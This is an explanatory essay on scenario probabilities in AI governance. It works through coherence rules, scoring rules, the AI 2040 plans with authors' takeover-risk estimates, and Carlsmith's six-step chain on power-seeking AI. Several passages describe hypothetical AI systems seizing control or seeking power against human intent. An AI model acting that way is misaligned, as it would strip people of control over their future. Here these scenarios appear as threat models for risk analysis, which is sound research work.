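# Eliciting and combining probabilities for AI governance scenarios

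## What it means to give a scenario a probability

In AI governance, governments, companies and international bodies set and enforce rules for artificial intelligence. People who plan for it cannot know what the world will be like when their rules apply, so many of them write scenarios that describe alternative futures, such as one in which the United States and China agree to slow down and one in which they race. Some also say how likely each future is. AI 2040, for instance, sets out five plans and gives a probability for each. Researchers who study such probabilities ask how to get people to state them (elicitation), how to combine them, and how to judge whether they are any good.

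*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) reports that futures scholars admit to considerable confusion about what "scenario" means, and traces the complaint back to at least 1991. Planners can tolerate this confusion if they only want to stretch their colleagues' imaginations, but a probability such as 20% has to be the probability of something definite.

Three invented scenarios that run to the end of 2035 are enough to show what giving a scenario a probability involves. The first is a deal, the second is a race, and the third is neither.

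### From a story to a class of outcomes

Suppose the deal is described as a story. In March 2031, after a cyberattack on a power grid, American and Chinese negotiators meet in Geneva and sign a treaty that caps the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. By autumn, inspectors are in the data centres. This story has practically no chance of happening as written, because the month, the city, the trigger and the inspectors would all have to be right, but a reader may well find it believable.

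Counts by Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI, show how quickly possible scenarios multiply. The group treats a scenario as a combination of parameters set to particular values. A parameter is a feature of the world that matters for strategy, such as how soon human-level AI arrives or how hard it is to make safe. Two parameters with three values each make nine scenarios. Hua and Belfield used five parameters in a study of EU competition law and got 486 scenarios. Kilian and colleagues used fourteen and got 15,116,544. If Kilian and colleagues' scenarios were all equally likely, each would have a probability of about one in 15 million.

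The possible combinations of parameter values are not equally likely, because some values tend to go together and others are hardly compatible. Kilian and colleagues used expert forecasts to reduce their millions of combinations to four clusters. But if an author has an 80% chance of being right about each of the fourteen parameters, independently of the rest, the chance of being right about all of them is 0.8^14, or about 4%. Adding details such as a month or a city would lower it further.

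Adding detail to a scenario can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because the detailed version can't be true unless the simpler one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates this with George Eliot's novels. If she wrote more than six, she wrote more than five, so nobody should be more confident of the first claim than of the second. In the same way, a treaty signed in Geneva in March 2031 can't be more probable than a treaty signed somewhere at some time.

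So the number has to attach to a whole class of outcomes. Philosophers of probability already treat claims this way: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. A scenario, on this reading, is the set of all outcomes that would count as that future coming about, and somebody has to say what counts. For the invented set:

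- **Deal**: an agreement between the United States and China that caps the size of AI training runs enters into force before the end of 2035.
- **Race**: no such agreement enters into force by then, and on the last day of 2035 both governments are funding programmes to build the world's most capable AI system.
- **Neither**: every other outcome.

The Geneva story is now one of many scenarios that count as a "deal", including a treaty that follows no crisis. Any boundary produces awkward cases, and this one includes a treaty that both sides sign, bring into force and ignore, but excludes an unwritten understanding that both sides keep for a decade. An author who dislikes these results can redraw the boundary, but must do so before asking anyone for a probability. Otherwise two people who agree entirely about what will happen may answer 20% and 60% because only one of them counted unwritten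 understandings.

### Why the list needs an "other"

A partition is a list of scenarios of which exactly one must happen, so the scenarios cannot overlap and must cover every possible outcome.

In ordinary speech, the same future can be both a "deal" and a "race". For example, two governments might race until 2033 and then sign a treaty. The definition of "race" includes the words "no such agreement", so this future counts only as a "deal".

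Coverage is harder, because it is easy to overlook what is missing from a list of good stories. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, examined a set of scenarios from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. They found no path that combined low economic growth with low temperatures at the end of the century, or high growth with high temperatures. Both combinations are conceivable, but the set lacked them because Oxford Economics began from hand-picked narratives. The US Climate Change Science Program's report *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007) suggests that gaps are to be expected more generally, because a few scenarios cannot cover every possibility when they vary along several dimensions. It also warns that users tend to mistake the range of a published set for the full range of possible outcomes. According to the report, adding one vivid and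 unlikely future may make this worse, because users then overrate that future and neglect other unlikely ones.

The remedy in the invented set is "Neither". It is easy to overlook because it has no story, but it covers many outcomes, such as a war over Taiwan, a long stall in the technology, one government shutting down its own programme, or a company getting ahead of both states. Without it, the list would contain only two stories, and there would be no reason for their probabilities to add up to any particular total.

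### Credences and how they fit together

A credence is one person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. An analyst might have a credence of 20% in a deal, 50% in a race and 30% in neither. She has no record of past cases from which to calculate these numbers. *Global-Change Scenarios* contrasts this kind of probability with that of the daily high temperature at O'Hare Airport in November, whose distribution anyone can learn by repeated observation. Probabilities for future conditions always contain some judgement, however much data and modelling go into them.

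Credences are judgements, but to be coherent they must obey the rules of probability. For a finite partition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three rules: no credence is negative, the credences in the partition sum to 1, and the credence in any broader claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities it contains. The analyst's credences of 20%, 50% and 30% satisfy the second rule because they sum to 100%. By the third rule, her credence in "no deal" must be 80%, the sum of her credences in a race and in neither a deal nor a race.

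The best-known argument for following the rules of probability uses bets. Suppose someone gives 75% to a deal and 30% to no deal, and will pay up to the matching price for a bet on each. He pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if there is a deal, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if there isn't. He has spent $105 and will collect exactly $100 whether or not there is a deal. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The argument has known weaknesses. A person may be confident of something and still hate betting on it, and a sure loss of money seems to be a practical reason to change one's beliefs rather than a reason connected with truth. Some philosophers therefore prefer an argument from accuracy, which is easier to follow once there is a way to measure accuracy.

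Coherence is a weak requirement. Another analyst could put the deal at 2% or at 90% and be just as coherent. Subjective Bayesians hold that no further rule governs where a person starts. Objective Bayesians want one, typically that credence should be spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. In the invented set, that would give each scenario a third. But if "neither" is split into "war" and "all the rest", the same rule lowers the deal's probability to a quarter. One reason the rule remains controversial is that its results depend on how the possibilities are listed.

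### Weighing harm across the scenarios

Planners mostly want the chances of scenarios for the sake of something further. Call it harm, and let it mean an AI-caused disaster that kills at least a million people before 2050. The analyst thinks harm more likely after a race than after a deal, which is to say that she has conditional probabilities: probabilities of one thing on the assumption that another is the case. The usual definition is a ratio,

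P(harm given race) = P(harm and race) / P(race),

which applies whenever P(race) is above zero. In words: of all the credence she has placed on a race, what share lies on races that end in harm?

Say her answers are 5% given a deal, 20% given a race and 10% given neither. The law of total probability then fixes her overall credence in harm. For any partition,

P(harm) = sum of P(scenario) × P(harm given scenario).

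With her numbers,

P(harm) = (0.20 × 0.05) + (0.50 × 0.20) + (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.14.

Her overall probability of harm is 14%, the only total consistent with her six inputs. Under one version of the coherence rules described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she did not need to have a credence in the total beforehand. But if she has been telling people 25%, she has to revise either that figure or her inputs. Changing only the chances of the three scenarios would not be enough to reach 25%, because the total is a weighted average of the probabilities of harm in each scenario and cannot exceed the largest of them, which is 20%.

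The formula also shows how an incomplete list distorts the estimate of harm. Omitting "neither" and scaling up the other two scenarios to fill the gap raises the probability of the deal to 29% and the race to 71%, and puts the probability of harm at about 16%. The error is small only because the missing scenario falls between the other two in danger. If "neither" had been the most dangerous of the three, omitting it would have hidden most of the risk.

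The analyst can use the same numbers to update on news. Suppose both governments bind themselves by law to accept no cap before 2036, and she thinks this rules out a deal. The probability of a deal drops to zero. She rescales the other two probabilities by a common factor, which keeps their ratio at five to three and gives 62.5% for the race and 37.5% for neither. The probability of harm rises to about 16%. She can also run the calculation backwards. If she learned only that the disaster had happened, she should put the probability that a race came before it at 0.10 / 0.14, or 71%.

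The 20% for "harm given race" is an average over very different worlds, from cautious races to reckless ones. The gap between 5% and 20% does not measure how much a treaty would reduce the risk, because governments that sign treaties may be more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the gap.

In slides from 2014, the climate scenario researchers Van Vuuren and Riahi suggested that assigning probabilities is much easier once one assumes that a stringent climate policy exists than for the emergence of the policy itself. Rebonato and colleagues divide the calculation similarly. They derive a distribution of temperatures for each path of emissions, then weight those distributions by the probability of the path. This division may not help as much with AI. A climate modeller can use physics to turn an assumed path of emissions into temperatures, but an analyst who assumes a treaty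 on training runs has nothing comparable. Her 5% may therefore be as much a matter of judgement as her 20% for the treaty.

### Two things people call "combining"

The analyst has just combined probabilities across scenarios. All the numbers were hers, and coherence dictated the method.

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a deal at 20% and a colleague puts it at 40%. Combining their probabilities into a single figure is known as pooling. Their disagreement doesn't make either of them incoherent, because the rules of coherence apply to each person's credences separately. Those rules don't require the combined figure to be 30%, and different pooling rules give different figures. Pooling is easy to confuse with combining one person's probabilities across scenarios, because both often use a weighted average. Across scenarios, the weights are the probabilities of the scenarios, whereas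 in pooling they express how much one trusts each person, which is a separate judgement that somebody has to defend.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of the claims rated 20% come true. A single case can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, so the example here makes the generous assumption that there are 100 comparable rivalries between pairs of states over a new technology. Twenty of them end in a deal. Three forecasters each give a probability of a deal in every case before it is settled.

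| Forecaster | Stated chance of a deal | Rivalries with that forecast | Deals among them | Share that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| B | 5% | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| C | 50% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| C | 25% | 80 | 4 | 5% |

A is perfectly calibrated but of very little use. It gives the overall rate for every case, so a diplomat can't use its forecasts to decide which rivalries are worth a visit. B is also calibrated, and the diplomat can use its forecasts to decide where to go. C sorts the cases exactly as B does, but its probabilities are much too low for the promising group and much too high for the other.

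To rank the three one needs a score that rewards both virtues. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, in the form where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. For a forecast of 80% for a deal:

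- If the deal comes, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the logarithmic score is −ln 0.8 = 0.22.
- If it doesn't, the Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the logarithmic score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

Averaged over the 100 rivalries, B has a Brier score of 0.07, C 0.12 and A 0.16. The logarithmic score ranks them in the same order, at 0.26, 0.41 and 0.50. C scores better than A despite being badly calibrated, even though A is perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecaster.

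The Brier and logarithmic scores, where lower is better, are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes a deal is 80% likely and reports 80% expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.20. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 100% risks an infinite penalty, because it gives the alternative a probability of zero. The two rules differ most at such extremes. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% receive nearly the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

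The bettor who gave 75% to a deal and 30% to no deal has a total Brier score, over his two claims, of 0.1525 if the deal comes and 1.0525 if it doesn't. Had he said 72.5% and 27.5%, which sum to 100%, he would have scored 0.15125 or 1.05125, which is closer to the truth in both cases. The argument from accuracy generalizes this result: for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens.

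A whole partition can also be scored, by adding up the squared errors on all its entries. If the race comes about, the analyst's probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% get a Brier score of 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38. Some authors use this sum even when there are only two outcomes, which gives double the score of squaring the error on one outcome, so Brier scores from different works need checking before anyone compares them. A conditional probability can be scored only if its condition occurs, so after a race, her 5% for harm given a deal can never be scored.

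## Scenario sets whose authors state the chances

The analyst in the invented example estimated the probability of each scenario and the probability of harm if it happened. Five of the six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* have estimated both for real proposals. The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to build AI that ends either in extinction or in a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* came out in July 2026 and recommends a way to avoid both endings.

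In the story, a US president must decide in 2029 what to do about companies that are close to automating their own research. There are five plans to choose from:

- **Plan A, verified slowdown.** The US and China agree to slow down, inspect each other's data centres and make almost all AI research public. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, arrives around 2040 instead of around 2030.
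- **Plan B, sabotage.** The US attacks China's AI programme, by cyber or physical means, and spends the wider lead on safety.
- **Plan C, burn the lead.** The leading company spends part of its existing lead on safety. In a variant called C+, domestic regulation buys the time.
- **Plan D, race.** Companies go at nearly full speed and give safety a small share of their resources, though at least 1%.
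- **Plan S, shutdown.** Governments halt progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

Eli Lifland, one of the six, compared the plans in a supplement. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) tabulates Lifland's figures as they stood in early October. The figures are therefore second-hand, and Hamamoto is a consultant who wrote his article with the help of AI. In the table, "takeover" means that AIs with goals nobody intended seize control, and the risk of takeover is 100% minus the probability Lifland gives for avoiding it.

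| Plan | Chance that it happens (range over five authors) | Takeover risk if it happens (Lifland) | Chance of a great future if it happens (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–15% | 28% | 42% |
| B | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | 8–25% | 55% | 25% |
| C | 10–20% | 60% | 20% |
| D | 25–50% | 75% | 10% |

Plan S has no row because the authors count it under "Other".

The columns are easy to mix up. In the first version of his article, Hamamoto gave 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, but it is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if Plan A happens. Lifland puts the chance that Plan A happens between 3% and 15%, so his estimates imply a 1.3% to 6.3% chance that it happens and leads to a great future.

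The ranges in the second column show how much five people disagree, not how unsure each of them is. For Plan D, Thomas Larsen gives 50%, Daniel Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30%, Ryan Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. Without Larsen, the range would be 25–30%. All five think Plan D is the most likely of the plans.

### What counts as Plan A

The summary of 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives a different range, putting the authors' chance for Plan A "(or something like it)" at 5–20%. The words in brackets may explain the gap, because they broaden the class of outcomes. That class could include many similar plans, such as the "Plan A*" that one reader proposed in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, which would restrict computing power heavily but let research on algorithms continue. The authors may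 also have changed their minds after July, since they were still revising their supplements in September.

80,000 Hours also reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. This is harder to reconcile with the supplement, where the authors' individual estimates of the chance of takeover under Plan A range from 19% to 30%. If every takeover were a total catastrophe, total catastrophe would be at least as likely as takeover. Perhaps Kokotajlo thinks that people could survive some takeovers tolerably well. Or he may have been assuming that Plan A is carried out well. Elsewhere in the interview, he says that humanity would probably solve alignment (getting AIs to have the goals people intend) if it did Plan A "really well".

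Because the authors keep revising *AI 2040*, Hamamoto advises anyone who quotes its numbers to note which version they used.

The boundaries between the plans matter as much as the version. Lifland's supplement partly turns the five stories into five classes of outcomes by setting thresholds. A future counts as Plan C only if the leading company slows down by at least a month, and as C+ only if it slows down by at least two. A race that gives safety less than 1% of resources counts as "Plan E" rather than Plan D.

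But a single history can pass through several plans. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plans B, C and D might each begin with failed negotiations. He also now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would start as C+ and end as Plan A. In the blogger Zvi's collection *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written but hopes that attempting it would persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. Assigning each history to exactly one plan therefore requires fixing the moment at which it is labeled. One option is to use the plan in force on the day AI first automates coding.

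### Greenblatt's earlier plans

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already published his own set of scenarios in October 2025. Greenblatt (2025) sorts futures by how much political will there is to deal with the risk of AI takeover, from Plan A, with the most, to Plan E, with almost none. *AI 2040* reuses his letters with somewhat different meanings.

| Letter | Greenblatt, 2025 | *AI 2040*, 2026 |
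|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation buys ten years | A US–China deal makes the last stretch of development take about six years |
| B | The US government secures one to three years of lead | The US sabotages China to widen its lead |
| C | The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | The leading company gives up part of its lead, or regulation slows it (C+) |
| D | A small team inside a company gets limited computing power for safety | Companies race and give safety at least 1% of resources |
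| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Companies race and give safety less than 1% |
| S | No counterpart | Governments halt frontier development |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under his Plan E. Lifland also gives 75%, but for *AI 2040*'s Plan D, which Greenblatt puts at 45%. For *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the lowest estimate from a group that includes Greenblatt is 19%, nearly three times the 7% he gave his own Plan A nine months earlier. He may have become more pessimistic, but the plans also differ, including in length (ten years versus six).

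It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the chances from *AI 2040* by the risks in Greenblatt's post, because the product would mix two definitions of each plan and usually two people's estimates. Multiplying a probability by a risk makes sense only if both come from the same person and refer to the same class of outcomes.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an earlier list of personal probabilities in *My views on doom* (2023), in which some of the outcomes include others. An AI takeover is one way humanity might irreversibly damage its future, so his probability for the damage already includes his probability for a takeover. A reader who adds up every line counts some futures twice. The plans in *AI 2040* are meant to be mutually exclusive, so their contributions can be added.

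### The total for one author

Lifland is the best candidate for a worked total, because his takeover risks are available for five of the plans. He gives Plan D a 25% chance of happening and a 75% risk of takeover, so it contributes

0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875,

or about 19 percentage points, to his overall probability of takeover. Kokotajlo's equivalent is 0.30 × 0.90, or 27 points, and Greenblatt's is 0.28 × 0.45, or about 13. They nearly agree on how likely the race is. What separates them is how dangerous they think it would be, so a better forecast of whether governments will choose Plan D would do little to settle their disagreement.

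Hamamoto breaks the chances down by author only for Plan D. Lifland is one of the five people the table's ranges cover, so his other probabilities must lie within those ranges. This is enough to calculate his lowest and highest possible totals.

The invented set of a deal, a race and neither illustrates the method. Suppose the analyst replaces her single figures with ranges of 10–30% for the deal, 40–80% for the race and 20–30% for neither. Her risks of harm are still 5%, 20% and 10%. The low ends of her ranges sum to 70% and the high ends to 140%, so neither set of probabilities is coherent. She therefore can't find the range for the total risk by multiplying all the low ends by the risks and then all the high ends, which would give 10.5% to 20.5%.

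To find the lowest coherent total, she starts every scenario at its low end. This leaves 30 points of probability to hand out, and she gives them to the safest scenario first. The deal takes 20 before it reaches its ceiling of 30%, and the remaining 10 go to "neither", which is the next safest. The total is

(0.30 × 0.05) + (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.125.

For the highest total she gives the spare points to the most dangerous scenario first. The race takes all 30:

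(0.10 × 0.05) + (0.70 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.165.

Her risk of harm is therefore between 12.5% and 16.5%. No other allocation gives a risk outside this range, because moving probability from a safer scenario to a more dangerous one always raises the total. The probability of the race can never reach 80%, since the other two scenarios must total at least 30%. If the low ends had summed to more than 100%, or the high ends to less than 100%, no coherent set of probabilities would have fitted the ranges.

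Taking midpoints doesn't avoid the problem. Hers are 20%, 60% and 25%, which sum to 105%. Scaling them down to sum to 100% would lower "neither" to 23.8%, which would be wrong if she had been certain that it was exactly 25% and had given ranges only for the other two. The midpoints of the five ranges in *AI 2040* sum to 89.5%. If "Other" were given the missing 10.5%, the probability of a shutdown and everything else unlisted would depend on where the ranges happen to end. The midpoint for Plan D is 37.5%, which is higher than four of the five authors' figures. Finding one figure to represent all five authors requires pooling their probabilities, and a range doesn't give enough information to do that.

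Lifland puts Plan D at 25%, and the low ends of his ranges for the other four plans bring the sum to 54%. At those probabilities, the five plans contribute 34 percentage points of takeover risk. The remaining 46 points of probability can go to Plans A, B, C+ and C, up to their ceilings, or to "Other", for which he gives no takeover risk estimate. His total takeover risk could therefore be as low as 34% if "Other" were perfectly safe, or as high as 80% if it always led to takeover.

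A narrower answer needs an assumption about "Other". "Other" includes Plan S, which the authors think might be better than Plan A, and Plan E, which they think is worse than Plan D. If its average risk lies between those of Plans A and D (28% and 75%), Lifland's total probability of takeover is between 47% and 68%. That gap comes entirely from the 46 unallocated percentage points. Someone who ignored "Other" and used the ends of the ranges would have reported 34% to 56%, missing the upper part of the true range.

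These limits assume that Lifland's risks are exact, but he says he is "very much not confident" in them. In the chapter on Plan C, he puts the risk of takeover at about 50%, whereas his supplement implies 60%. The supplement's figures are also medians over the ways governments and companies might carry out each plan, but the law of total probability uses averages. If a plan had three equally likely versions with risks of 10%, 20% and 90%, the median would be 20% but the average would be 40%. Lifland also assumes that each plan starts in early 2029, and a race that starts in 2027 might be more or less dangerous.

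### What the total implies about priorities

People who want to reduce the risk of takeover can try to make a given scenario safer, or they can try to make a safer scenario more likely. The formula for the total shows what each is worth. Write p for the probability of a scenario and r for the risk within it, so that the total R is the sum of p × r over all the scenarios. If the risk within one scenario changes and nothing else does,

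change in R = p × (change in r).

If a small amount of probability m moves from scenario 1 to scenario 2,

change in R = m × (r₂ − r₁).

The probabilities of the scenarios themselves do not appear in the second case. Moving a point into an unlikely scenario is worth as much as moving one into a likely scenario if the difference in risk is the same.

On Lifland's figures, cutting the risk within Plan D from 75% to 65% would lower the total risk by 2.5 points. A ten-point cut within Plan A would lower it by between 0.3 and 1.5 points. Moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by 0.47 points, and moving one from Plan D to Plan C by only 0.15. A campaign that shifts one point from Plan D to Plan A is therefore worth as much as a technique that takes 1.9 points off the risk within Plan D. That shift would be worth 0.37 points instead of 0.47 if safety researchers had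 already brought the risk within Plan D down to 65%.

Greenblatt concludes that effort should go mostly to Plans C and D. If he means preparing for those futures, the formula gives his conclusion a good deal of support. His Plan A has a takeover risk of 7%, so even if it had a one in five chance of happening, removing all its risk would lower the total by only 1.4 points. Cutting the risk by ten points in a scenario with a 40% chance would lower the total by four points. His Plan E is very dangerous, but hardly anyone in it is working on safety, so better techniques might go unused. Plans C and D are more promising because they still carry a lot of risk and have people inside the companies who can work on reducing it.

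The formula leaves out how much work is needed to cut the risk by a percentage point. The supplement to *AI 2040* has relevant figures, though for its own plans. It gives Plan A a million researcher-years of safety work and Plan D only 200. Ten more researcher-years would increase the total by 5% under Plan D and by 0.001% under Plan A. Unless the extra work in a race is nearly worthless, a researcher today can probably do more for Plan D than for Plan A, which favours Greenblatt's conclusion.

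The formula is weaker as a guide to political work. Moving one point of probability from Greenblatt's Plan E to his Plan A would lower the total by 0.68 points. If Plan D had a 40% chance, researchers would have to cut its risk by 1.7 points to match that. Whether a given sum of money would achieve more through political work or research depends on how responsive governments are, which the formula doesn't measure. Greenblatt says that in Plan E the focus has to be on increasing political will. If "effort on Plan D" meant making Plan D more likely, it would help only if the added probability came from Plan E, and would presumably make things worse if it came from Plans A, B or C.

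The gains from shifting probability may also be smaller than estimated. Lifland's 28% is the risk for a typical Plan A, but the extra Plan A that a campaign brings about would come from a government that was nearly unwilling to sign, and so may not be typical. Such a government might allow fewer inspections or leave the deal sooner. If the risk in that marginal Plan A were 50%, moving one percentage point of probability to it from Plan D would reduce overall risk by 0.25 points instead of 0.47.

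### Probabilities that depend on advocacy

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", but thinks it "plausible enough to aim for" and is trying to bring it about. Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and the team added a one-page summary for policymakers to its site that month. Their 3–15% estimate is therefore partly a forecast of their own influence. A low estimate can discourage people whose support would make the plan more likely, and a high one might persuade them that it no longer needs their help.

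A forecaster can allow for this in principle. Suppose supporters of a deal work harder when its chances look better, so that its actual chance is 4% plus half the figure the forecaster publishes. If she publishes 20%, the actual chance is 14%, and if she publishes 2%, it is 5%. Only 8% is still correct once people have read it. If readers respond more sharply, more than one figure may stay correct, for example a low one that makes supporters give up and a high one that brings them in. The forecaster then can't use the evidence to choose between them, because whichever she published would turn out to be correct.

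Many objections to Plan A treat its probability as settled. Zvi lists "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" among the most common, and answers both with "Not with that attitude." That reply is fair to anyone who can influence the outcome, but it doesn't help a company that has to plan for whatever governments do. Kokotajlo similarly says "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Greenblatt agrees that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but thinks something like it is worth pushing for. Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic, because the value of a campaign depends on how many percentage points of probability it can shift and how much safer the new scenario is. The starting probability, whether 3% or 15%, matters only if it affects the size of that shift.

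For an outsider, the most useful forecast is one that includes the advocacy that is likely to happen. An advocate needs two conditional probabilities instead, one on the assumption that the campaign goes ahead and one on the assumption that it doesn't. Suppose these are 12% and 6%, and the campaign has an 80% chance of going ahead. The outsider's forecast is then

(0.80 × 0.12) + (0.20 × 0.06) = 0.108,

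or about 11%. The six-point gap may overstate the campaign's effect, because people tend to campaign when politicians are already receptive. A fairer comparison holds the attitude of the government fixed and asks what difference the campaign would make to it.

Forecasters can avoid part of the difficulty by choosing conditions that advocates don't control. Lifland's risk estimates assume that each plan is attempted from early 2029 and leave out how a government came to attempt it. Greenblatt's levels of political will do much the same. *AI 2040* suggests a more specific condition. In its versions of Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the US won't let China verify US compliance. A forecaster could therefore estimate the probability that China accepts a deal if the US offers to open its data centres to Chinese inspectors. American campaigners have little influence over China's answer,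 so their efforts would hardly change this probability. They mainly influence whether the US makes the offer, which a forecaster can estimate separately under a stated assumption about how hard they campaign.

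## Estimates built as a chain of conditional steps

Lifland's 75% risk of takeover under Plan D is a single judgement about a long sequence of events. A forecaster can also split such a sequence into steps, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This rule always holds, so if the result is wrong, either the estimates are wrong or the outcome can come about without all three steps.

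The best-known chain of this kind in AI risk comes from Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have taken power from humanity for good. He has in mind systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The chain has six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

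1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65%.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
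6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to humanity: 95%.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six steps.

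The total doubles to 10% if the first five estimates each rise by only about 15% of their value (65% to 75%, 80% to 92%, 40% to 46%, and so on). When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for the steps, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. With six equally likely steps, each would need a probability of about 46% to give a total of 1%, and about 86% to give 40%. Many people would struggle to say which of those two probabilities better describes a step such as the third. Carlsmith says that even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he is thinking about.

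### Where the forecasters disagree

Ten reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities, and the highest total was roughly a million times the lowest. Nate Soares was near the top, with more than 77%. He writes in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he expects governments and companies to respond incompetently to the danger, even after clear warnings. He used only three steps, giving 85% to APS systems becoming feasible, 95% to alignment being hard if they do, and 95% to catastrophe if both are true.

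Carlsmith's appendix contains a three-step version of his argument, with nearly the same steps as Soares's. His figures are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The number of steps therefore can't explain why the two disagree. They differ most on the last step, where Soares's figure is almost five times Carlsmith's.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, to estimate the probability of each of the six steps. Open Philanthropy paid for the work, which Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters first made their estimates alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for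 a last round in May 2023. The figures below are medians of everyone's final forecasts.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Product so far, Carlsmith | Product so far, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
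| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three steps, and after four steps the two products are close. Carlsmith's estimate for the fifth step is eight times higher, so most of the disagreement is about whether people could still stop AI systems that had already done enormous damage. Comparing only the totals, 5% for Carlsmith and 0.2% for the superforecasters, would not have revealed this. Locating disagreement in this way is the best reason for using a chain. Part of the remaining gap comes from the sixth step, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics.

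He revised his view only a little. The reviewers' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

The superforecasters' median for the whole chain was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the steps. Taking medians can produce such a gap even if splitting the question didn't lower anyone's estimates. Suppose three forecasters estimate two steps. The first says 20% and 60%, the second 60% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, which gives a product of 4%. But if the forecasters each multiply their own estimates correctly, their totals are 12%, 12% and 4%, with a median of 12%.

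The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI (AI that can do roughly whatever people can) by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, given that AGI arrived by 2070. Together, these answers imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe. The later deadline and the different definition of the technology may account for some of the difference from 1%.

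### The multiple-stage fallacy

Before the 2016 US primaries, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. By March, Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance. Silver's method implied 25%, because he had given Trump even odds at best for each of the last two stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares works, uses the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to criticise this way of estimating.

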